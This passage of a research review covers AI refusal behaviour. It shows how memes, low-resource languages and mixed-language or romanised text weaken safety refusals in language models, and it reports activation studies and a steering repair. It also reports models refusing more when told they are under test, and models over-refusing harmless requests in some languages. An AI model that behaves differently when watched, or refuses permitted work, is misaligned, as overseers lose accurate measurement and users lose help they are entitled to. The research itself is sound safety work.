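One explanation is that these models learned to refuse mainly from text. Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an image-processing component to an existing language model. In the LLaVA models, a simple added layer converts the image component's output into a form the language model can process. If its refusal training contained only written requests, the language model never learned to refuse when part of the input was a picture. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, with pictures in place of languages.

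A second explanation is that the harm may be visible only when the picture and caption are read together. A request for ten more captions in the same style is harmless when the meme is about roses, but not when it is about how an ethnic group smells. A model that doesn't combine the picture and caption has no basis for refusing. Benign confounders isolate this difficulty, which would affect a model even if its refusal training included many pictures.

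The two explanations lead to different predictions. If refusal training on text is the problem, almost any picture should weaken refusal, even one that adds nothing to the request. If hidden meaning is the problem, only requests whose harm depends on the picture should get through.

The MemeSafetyBench results fit the first explanation better. The benchmark's instructions mostly state the harmful task in words, which is why models refused 65% of them with no picture. Adding a meme left those words in place, yet refusal fell by 25 points. The partial recovery in conversation also fits, because once a model has described a meme, some of the picture's content is present as text, the form in which the model learned to refuse. Lee and colleagues lean towards an explanation closer to the second, suggesting that the memes' implicit harmful meanings and complexity may disturb the model's judgement.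 That might account for the extra effect of memes over artificial images, but it does not explain why a picture of plain words also lowered refusal.

Neither explanation has been tested directly here. A simple test would be to attach a blank image or an unrelated landscape photo to the same instructions. If refusal fell as far as it did with memes, the picture's meaning could not be the cause. Researchers would also need to know how many pictures each model's refusal training contained to decide whether to add more.

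MemeSafetyBench also leaves open the prediction that models refuse less often when a request's meaning depends on the image and text together. It adds a picture to a request that is usually harmful already, rather than splitting the request between picture and caption.

### Recognising a hateful meme and refusing a request

Classifying memes and refusing harmful requests about them are overlapping skills, but a model can be good at one and bad at the other. An assistant has to judge what the user wants done with a meme, so a classifier's label for the meme is often not enough to decide whether to refuse. An assistant should refuse to write a scam email even if the attached meme is harmless, and it should usually help a moderator who asks for a translation of a hateful meme. If it based refusals only on whether it detected a hateful meme, it would write the scam email and refuse to help the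 moderator.

An assistant needs both skills when a request depends on the meme for its meaning, such as a request for more captions in the same style. If it misreads the meme, it will also misjudge the request, and platforms' long difficulty with irony and local references is a good reason to expect mistakes. *Multi3Hate* suggests that some of these mistakes will be disputes over standards, because people in different countries would disagree about which captions the assistant should refuse to write.

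Recognizing harm is not enough, however, because an assistant must also refuse, a separate step that a platform's classifier doesn't have. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model refused 56% of MemeSafetyBench's harmful instructions as plain text, but fewer than 10% when a meme came with them. The wording was the same both times, so the model was evidently able to refuse many of these requests, and the meme somehow kept it from doing so. Better meme classification would therefore help an assistant with requests whose harm lies in the meme, but it might not help with requests that the model already refuses as plain text.

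## Refusal experiments across languages, scripts and mixed-language text

Researchers test refusal across languages by giving a model the same harmful request in each language and counting how often it declines. In 2023 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. In later studies, the gap ranges from about two points to more than 90.

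### Three small models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues used harmful requests from English safety benchmarks and ordinary instructions from a public dataset, both translated into 22 other languages with Google Translate. They gave each of three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, except in the last column, which shows how often they refused harmless requests in low-resource languages.

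| Model | English | All high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9% | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Average | 93.4% | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The low-resource average combines models with very different refusal rates. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. The amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to how often models refuse. Llama refused less often in Japanese (57.0%) than in Hindi (67.0%), although Japanese has more web text.

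In high- and medium-resource languages, the models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests on average. The low-resource average is higher largely because of Yoruba, and it falls to 6.5% when Yoruba is excluded. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in any low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals in these two languages therefore depended little on whether a request was harmful, although the models' internal activity usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

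All three are open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates are good evidence about small models that people can run on their own computers, but weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. The harmless requests were also ordinary instructions, which a model is less likely to refuse than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### A joint test by government institutes

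AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, found much smaller gaps. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Human annotators judged a response "acceptable" if it was safe and relevant, whether or not the model had refused.

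Annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses on average and 73.7% of the other's. The published results don't show which model got which score. Both models scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. On privacy, the highest-scoring other language was about 8 points above English for one model and 14 for the other.

Some gaps are larger than those in the overall figures. On prompts designed to override its earlier instructions, one model failed 63.7% of the tests in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within one category of harm.

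In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. They also did this in English, particularly in answers about privacy. Software that checks the start of a response for an apology or a warning would count these answers as refusals.

A comparison of Farsi and English responses found subtler differences. In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, usually because a generally safe answer contained one unsafe detail. Some acceptable answers were weaker in Farsi. When asked about denying girls an education, a model produced a strong condemnation in English but only mild disagreement in Farsi, along with a statement that girls could benefit from education. Answers in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean often lacked a direct "I cannot", and annotators linked this to local norms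 of politeness.

### Refusals and gibberish in Somali

A model can have a low refusal rate without giving harmful help. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and sorted the responses into refusals, compliance and "unclear" output. Unclear output included nonsense, answers in the wrong language and answers to a different question. Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali to see whether they could use the language at all.

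| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali requests answered helpfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

Refusal rates were 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English, but the models complied with only 30 of the 400 Somali requests. Aya's refusal rate was 78 points lower in Somali, yet it also complied less often (4% against 17% in English). How safe a model appears depends on how unclear answers are counted. Llama handled 88% of the Somali requests safely if unclear answers count as safe, and 7% if only refusals do.

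Only nine of the 30 compliant answers were coherent passages of Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Gemma was the best of the four models at Somali and refused harmful requests most often, but it also gave the largest number of usable harmful answers. This fits the idea that the risk may be greatest in languages a model knows fairly well, rather than in those it barely knows, but nine answers from one model are too few to establish it.

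Three of these models are the ones Aziz and colleagues tested, so some of the missing refusals in their low-resource languages may also have been muddled answers. A notable weakness of Dahir's study is that one person translated the requests, checked the automatic labels and graded the harmless answers. The English requests also came from widely used benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, which could make the gap larger than it would be for new requests.

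### Smaller gaps in newer and larger models

*AfriGuard* provides more recent evidence from English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. The researchers generated requests about local situations in English, translated them with Google Translate, and paid native speakers to check and correct the translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored each response out of 100 for how well it handled safety and for the quality of its language. Both versions of a request describe the same local situation, so a gap between their scores should reflect the language rather than unfamiliarity with local events.

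| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap was about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1. These scores also reflect how models answer harmless requests, so they are not refusal rates. An OpenAI judge may also favour an OpenAI model, and an average over ten languages could hide one weak language. A model that gives useful answers in both English and low-resource languages, and is about equally safe in each, would refute the first prediction. Even with these caveats, GPT-5.6 Luna comes close to being such a model.

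Refusal gaps between languages can also be small in open models. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Telling the models that they were undergoing a safety test raised refusal of harmful requests by 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages, which made the two rates equal. Without that notice, the rate in the Indian languages must have been only about four points lower than in English.

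### Why the gaps differ so much

Much of the variation comes from the choice of model. In Swahili, Gemma and Qwen differed by 63 points on identical requests, slightly more than Qwen's drop from English to the average for low-resource languages. Size explains only part of this difference, since Gemma 2 9B is barely larger than the other two models.

Which languages a model is trained on may matter more than its size. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily six models agree with a user's biased or harmful opinion, which is a different failure from answering a harmful request. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model designed for Indian languages, agreed about as often in a low-resource group that included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu as in high-resource languages. But in five languages almost absent from models' later training, including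 Khmer, Lao and Burmese, its rate of agreement was 36 points higher than in the high-resource group, the largest increase of any model tested.

The size of the gaps also depends on which languages are tested. Swahili was the only language in the joint exercise that Aziz and colleagues also tested and classed as low-resource. The same two models might have shown larger gaps if the exercise had used Amharic and Burmese instead of French and Mandarin.

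The choice of requests also affects the refusal rate. Aziz and colleagues also tested their three models on IndoSafety, the benchmark of Indonesian harms, in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The models refused 6.0% to 16.2% of its harmful requests. Some IndoSafety requests involve misleading information or excessive reliance on a chatbot, and a model can answer some of these safely by correcting the user. A low refusal rate is therefore less alarming here than it would be for requests to help with a violent crime.

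The choice of measure can change the result. In one part of the joint exercise, Japanese annotators graded 400 of one model's answers and counted 152 refusals, 167 other acceptable answers and 81 unacceptable ones. The refusal rate was therefore 38%, but the acceptability rate was 80%. A 10-point gap in acceptability is thus a different finding from a 10-point gap in refusal. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) similarly treats refusal and the safety of the response as separate outcomes.

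### Mixed, romanised and dialect text

Many people don't write in the standard languages that most tests use. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) compared English requests with versions that mix English and another language, and measured how often three small models gave harmful answers:

- **Phi, 4 billion parameters:** 36.6% in English and 68.7% in mixed text
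- **Llama 3.1 8B:** 74.8% and 84.1%
- **Mistral 7B:** 74.2% and 84.7%

Llama's rate of harmful answers reached 93.1% for mixtures with Hindi and 91.1% for mixtures with Arabic. The increases for Llama and Mistral look modest because both models already gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the English requests, so their rates could not have risen by much more than 25 points. Global Witness' advert tests had the same difficulty.

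These results support the prediction that refusal falls for mixed text, but a comparison with English alone cannot isolate the effect of mixing. A model that refuses fewer requests in Hindi than in English would probably also refuse fewer in a mixture of the two. A better test would give the model the same request in English, Hindi, romanised Hindi and a mixture. If refusal were lower in the mixture than in either language alone, mixing itself would be a problem. If it fell between the two, the Hindi in the mixture would be enough to explain the drop.

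Models perform poorly on romanised text even when they only have to recognise harm. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested models on instructions that mix English with romanised Hindi, Tamil, Bengali or Gujarati, and most scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. Platforms' language-detection software also handles this kind of writing badly. But detecting toxicity is a different task from refusing, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would refuse a harmful request written the same way.

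English safeguards may not cover Singlish, even though its many English words might lead a developer to assume they will. In an example from *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), the model Qwen answered a Singlish insult about disabled people with an insult of its own, although it safely refused toxic inputs in other languages. One example cannot establish a rate, but *Safe at the Margins* (2025) is better designed to measure one. It tests refusal on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless Singlish prompts and uses a toxicity detector built for Singlish.

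A model can respond safely without replying in the user's language, as the Cantonese tests in the joint exercise showed. One model answered Cantonese requests entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The other used Mandarin for 43% of its answers and a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin for 42%. The annotator still found safety in Cantonese reasonably good, and the models did not give unacceptable answers significantly more or less often than in English. They probably benefited from Cantonese's closeness to Mandarin, since the two share much of their vocabulary.

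Arabic dialects may be harder, if BSR was right about Meta's classifiers and Palestinian Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) contains safe and unsafe questions in standard Arabic and five dialects, including Palestinian, Egyptian and Moroccan. Under its guidelines, annotators write questions as a real person might, instead of translating them. Researchers could use these questions to test whether an assistant's refusals also vary by dialect.

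### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal does not follow one pattern across languages. Neuwinger and colleagues gave open models harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The table shows how often three of these models refused on safety grounds: the Swiss model Apertus, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo and Meta's Llama.

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
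| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 44.3% | 20.8% |
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |

Apertus refused more in English than in any of the other five languages, while Olmo refused more than four times as often in Czech, Arabic and Bengali as in English. Llama refused most in Amharic. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters often disagreed with the "harmless" labels. But disputed labels should affect every model, so they cannot explain why Apertus and Olmo show opposite patterns.

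Olmo's low rate in Amharic is not necessarily good, because its refusal training may also have little effect on harmful requests in that language. Facebook's lack of a Hebrew classifier had a similar result in May 2021.

Poor ability in a language can also produce refusals. In the Somali study, Aya refused 34% of harmless requests but only 5% of harmful ones. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. The most extreme case was Mistral 7B, which refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. Overall, models refused between 4% and 9% of the harmless control questions. These were plain factual or practical questions, such as the name of a state capital, so even a few per cent is hard to justify.

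Other studies have found little difference between languages. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models treat requests that would shift power between people or groups, cites a study in which refusal of harmless prompts did not clearly differ between English and African languages. It also cites work in which Chinese-made models refused questions about China's politics more often in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench*'s own requests avoid that subject, and 22 models refused them about as often in Chinese as on average across its eight languages. Developers or governments may want particular refusals in particular languages, so not every difference is a failure of cross-lingual transfer.

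Some models therefore wrongly refuse more harmless requests in low-resource languages or mixed-language text, as predicted, but others don't. Developers can't infer the over-refusal rate in one language from the rate in another, or from the language's resource level.

### Faults in the tests

Most of these tests used requests translated from English, and an accurate translation may still be something no native speaker would write. Aziz and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the originals. The lowest average similarity score was 88 out of 100, for harmful requests in Khmer. But a stiff, word-for-word translation can score very well on this check because it is easy to translate back into the original.

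In the joint exercise, English names left in translated requests accidentally created mixed-language text. The Farsi requests were in formal language, which differs considerably from what people type in a chat. One Cantonese request no longer tested anything because it involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in 2016 in Canada, where the annotator was working.

Model judges introduce errors of their own. The Japanese team compared its annotators' grades for the 400 answers with a model judge's:

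| Grade | Human annotators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 |
| Other acceptable answer | 167 | 292 |
| Unacceptable answer | 81 | 41 |

The judge missed more than half of the refusals and half of the unacceptable answers, so its "acceptable" labels were unreliable. The annotators had not accepted any answer it marked "unacceptable", so those labels were reliable. Across the exercise, judges erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Human and automatic grades differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

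The direction of the error varies, so researchers can't correct for it with one adjustment. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. The judge in the 23-language test tended to overcount refusals. In a check of 600 answers in low-resource languages, it counted 146 refusals and people counted 127, so the true refusal rates in those languages were probably a little lower than the published ones.

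The judge model in the Somali study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to classify 34 of the 800 responses, so Dahir labelled them by hand. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that the simpler refusal detector supplied with OR-Bench, a widely used test of over-refusal, works only in English. That paper added French and German keywords taken from models' refusals in those languages, because translated English phrases could miss how a model declines in German.

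The way responses are labelled can make a model look less consistent than it is. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. Their labels were "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous", but the guidelines also allowed a clear and appropriate refusal to count as "safe", so two equally good refusals could receive different labels. Exact agreement across 12 languages is also a demanding standard. If each version had an independent 85% chance of receiving the expected label, all 12 would receive it only 14% of the time. The 12.8% figure is evidence of inconsistency, but it does not mean that the other 87.2% of prompts each produced a dangerous answer in some language.

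Shah and colleagues avoided muddled answers by not letting the models write any. For each prompt they prepared two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user's opinion and one declining or disagreeing, and calculated which reply the model made more probable. A longer reply has a lower total probability simply because it contains more tokens, so they averaged the logarithm of the probability over the tokens:

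score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the reply, and each *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the agreeing reply has the higher score, the model counts as agreeing. Researchers could measure refusal in the same way, even in languages that a model can't write well. But a clumsy translation of one reply could lower its score for reasons unrelated to safety. A model that gives the safe reply a higher score might also write something else when answering freely.

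Telling models that they are being tested also changes how often they refuse. When Garg and colleagues told models that they were in a safety evaluation, refusal of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages and by about one point in English. Even a notice that an AI safety team would review the conversation raised refusal of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than a notice about ordinary logging. Most safety tests contain no such notice, so these increases don't measure how far ordinary tests overstate refusal. But a model that recognises a test from its style may refuse more often there than in everyday use, and that difference may vary between languages.

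Even with a perfect translation and a perfect judge, a test translated from English would miss harms absent from the original. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of English harms would be unlikely to mention those products. Better refusal training might not help either, because the user may have asked an innocent question, and a safe answer required accurate information about the products' toxicity.

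*AfriGuard* tries to cover such gaps with categories drawn partly from African work on AI policy, and with native speakers who judge whether each situation is realistic. When models had to sort requests into its ten categories of harm, even GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored only about 59% (F1), far below their results at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Grok 3, an American language model, wrote the situations, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Native speakers could reject a situation that seemed false, but the test could still miss dangers they knew about if Grok had not written about them.

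## Measurements inside models: is harm unrecognised or not acted on?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The answer is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from refusal rates which one happened. A model that doesn't recognise harm in Amharic has to learn more about the language, but one that does may only need a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

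Platforms have failed both to recognise harm and to act on it. In May 2021 Meta had no classifier to recognise hostile speech in Hebrew. When Facebook ignores a user's report of a hateful post, it fails to act on harm it has been told about. Investigators can often tell which failure occurred by interviewing staff and reading the company's records. To tell which occurred in a model, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes while it processes a request.

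### The harmfulness score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of the request, because the model's answer starts from there. In this work, "recognising" harm means only that activations for harmful requests differ consistently from those for harmless ones.

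Aziz and colleagues measure that difference with a harmfulness score. They average the activations for a set of harmful requests (H) and for a set of harmless ones (N), both taken from the ten high-resource languages. The direction from N to H, scaled to length 1, is

v = (H − N) / |H − N|

and the score of a request x with activation h(x) is its projection on that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with H = (7, 4) and N = (3, 1). The difference H − N is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A request with activation (5, 5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores 6 or more. The table gives invented scores for four harmful and four harmless requests in each of three languages. AUC is another name for AUROC, the measure used in the Hateful Memes competition.

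| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Language A | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Language B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.53 |

In both A and B, the model refuses one harmful request in four and no harmless ones. A threshold of 2.5 would separate harmful from harmless requests in A, where every harmful request scores above every harmless one, but no threshold would separate them in B. In English, a threshold of 2.5 would block three of the four harmless requests. Real models have no single cut-off like this, but their refusals do depend on the score.

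### Scores that are too low

The three small models that Aziz and colleagues tested mostly resembled language A. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance (0.5) in all of them, including languages in which a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. These figures use the benchmark's own labels, so they don't depend on a model judge.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. When the researchers artificially raised the scores in Qwen, it refused more often, and the low-resource languages needed a larger increase to reach their highest refusal rate. Weakening the signal behind these scores makes refusals less frequent, so the scores measure something that affects the model's behaviour.

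Other research also suggests that recognition and refusal can occur separately. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, models have one direction in their activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions and trains models to link them.

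The score used by Aziz and colleagues may mix harm with refusal. In high-resource languages, the models refused most harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. But if it reflected only refusal, the score should not separate harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models answer nearly everything.

### A repair with 64 examples

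If the scores are only too low, a developer could correct them without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the activation to classify requests as harmful or harmless. Their method raises the harmfulness score of a request classified as harmful, by an amount based on scores in high-resource languages, and lowers the score otherwise. They trained the classifier on requests in high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.

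They judged the repair by its selectivity, which is the harmful refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, in percentage points. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a selectivity of zero. The table gives averages for the three models in six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations, used the same examples here.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
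|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.8% | About 34 |
| Calibrated repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than leaving the models unchanged, because the extra requests it refused included as many harmless ones as harmful ones. AdaSteer did much worse. Aziz and colleagues adapted both methods to the task themselves, so the comparison may understate how well they work.

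The target-language examples mattered far more for one model than for the others:

| Model | Selectivity without repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The repair made Llama worse when it used only examples from high-resource languages. A developer who tested it only on Gemma and Qwen would have wrongly concluded that it needs no data from the target language.

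The repair slowed the models by about 2% or less and did not reduce their scores on a general knowledge test in four of the six languages. It also raised refusal rates on IndoSafety, which covers harms that people in Indonesia had described, from 6–16% to 60–89%. But it needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer can apply it to a closed commercial assistant.

### The case for weak recognition

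Earlier researchers had blamed the gap on poor recognition of harm. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a refusal direction for each of 14 languages from harmful and harmless requests, much as Aziz and colleagues later did. The directions were roughly parallel, and strengthening the English direction increased refusal in other languages. Gemma's refusal rate rose from 42% to 72% in Yoruba, and in most other languages it reached 100%.

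Wang and colleagues argue that the models still answered harmful requests because harmful and harmless requests overlap more outside English, and that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the two groups. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* likewise reports that models fail more often in languages where harmful requests are less clearly separated from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues also attribute this view to *The Hidden Space of Safety* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025), which compared models' internal representations before and after safety training.

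Wang and colleagues measured overlap with the silhouette score, which compares an activation's distance from others in its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet Llama refused 97% of harmful requests in German and only 17% in Yoruba. Separation measured this way therefore can't explain why Llama refused so many fewer harmful requests in Yoruba than in German.

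A model can also have a low silhouette score and a high AUC, because the silhouette score depends on the whole activation, while the AUC depends only on position along one direction. Two groups of activations can overlap in most directions and still differ reliably along one. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found heavy overlap in the same three models in which Aziz and colleagues found that harm was still detectable.

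### How far the shared direction extends

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and tested a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In English, the model refused 95% of harmful requests and had a silhouette score of 0.356.

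| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests refused | Refused after strengthening the English signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 75% | 99% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 8% | 57% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 12% | 59% |

These results support weak recognition as the explanation more strongly than Wang and colleagues' own figures do, because the languages with the most overlap also had by far the lowest refusal rates. The English signal increased refusals in all three languages, but more than 40% of harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir still went unrefused. Directions calculated from Tajik or Bashkir requests had no reliable effect on refusal in any language. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two other models, which tended to be safer in languages that shared more individual safety-related components with English.

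Part of the problem may be that a measurement at one layer can miss a signal that exists at others. Ivanova used layer 30 of the model, where the English signal was most useful. The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at that layer, but resembled it more in layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction resembled the English one more in layers 20 to 25.

This is also a reason to be cautious about Oppong and colleagues' work on African languages. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests reappeared in each language, mostly at layer 16. The share was usually under 10%, and sometimes negative, meaning that harmful requests moved in the opposite direction from English ones. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. In one example, Mistral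 wrote a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so it had evidently processed the meaning of the words.

Much of their evidence for recognition is weaker than that example. Literal translations and locally worded versions of the same harmful requests produced very similar directions, but this shows only that the model processed the two versions alike, and it could have missed the harm in both. The Amharic results are especially hard to interpret because the tokenisers broke Amharic words into many fragments, which may have distorted the activations before any safety-related processing.

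### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The most serious challenge to Aziz and colleagues is that the harmless requests in their test were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in style and vocabulary as well as in harm. A model could therefore separate the two groups without recognising harm.

Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* with a second set of requests, whose harmless examples sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. The table gives the classifier's AUC for Qwen2.5 7B in some of those languages.

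| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With ordinary requests, the classifier appeared to do almost as well in Amharic as in English. With the harder ones, it did little better than chance. Aya Expanse, another small model, gave similar results. Even request length was a clue in the easier test, giving an AUC of 0.688 on its own, compared with 0.534 in the harder test.

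Translation could account for some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests with a small translation model, which can easily turn an idiom such as "kill a program" into a literal threat. They checked the translations by translating them back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though the check could miss a few badly translated idioms. The number of fragments the tokeniser split words into also explained part of the drop, but Hindi was split about as finely as Amharic and its AUC fell far less.

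Both findings can be true. These models can apparently distinguish an obviously harmful request from a recipe in Amharic, but often answer the harmful one anyway. They are much worse at separating a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it. The calibrated repair should therefore help with the obvious cases, but its over-refusal rate of 12.7% was measured on ordinary instructions and could be considerably higher for questions that merely sound dangerous. Platforms face the same limit when they adjust a classifier's threshold.

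### Failures that remain after the repair

Aziz and colleagues also examined the harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse after the repair. Either the added classifier had labelled the request harmless, or it had labelled the request harmful and the model didn't refuse even with a higher score.

| Model | Harmful requests still not refused | Share labelled harmless | Share labelled harmful but not refused |
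|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 94% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50% | 50% |

A better classifier would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's. In Amharic, Qwen's worst language, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of harmful requests, yet more than half of all harmful requests were correctly labelled but not refused. The classifier missed only about 3% of IndoSafety's requests about regional sensitivities, but Llama failed to refuse half of these requests and Qwen 39%, even after the repair had raised their scores. A lack of local knowledge was apparently not the main obstacle there, although some of these requests may deserve a careful answer instead of a refusal.

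Some of these failures may occur because the model can't write the language well enough to refuse, rather than because it missed the harm or was willing to help. The judge in this study counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, and Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted Amharic script. Dahir found the same problem when testing in Somali. Raising the harmfulness score would not solve this problem.

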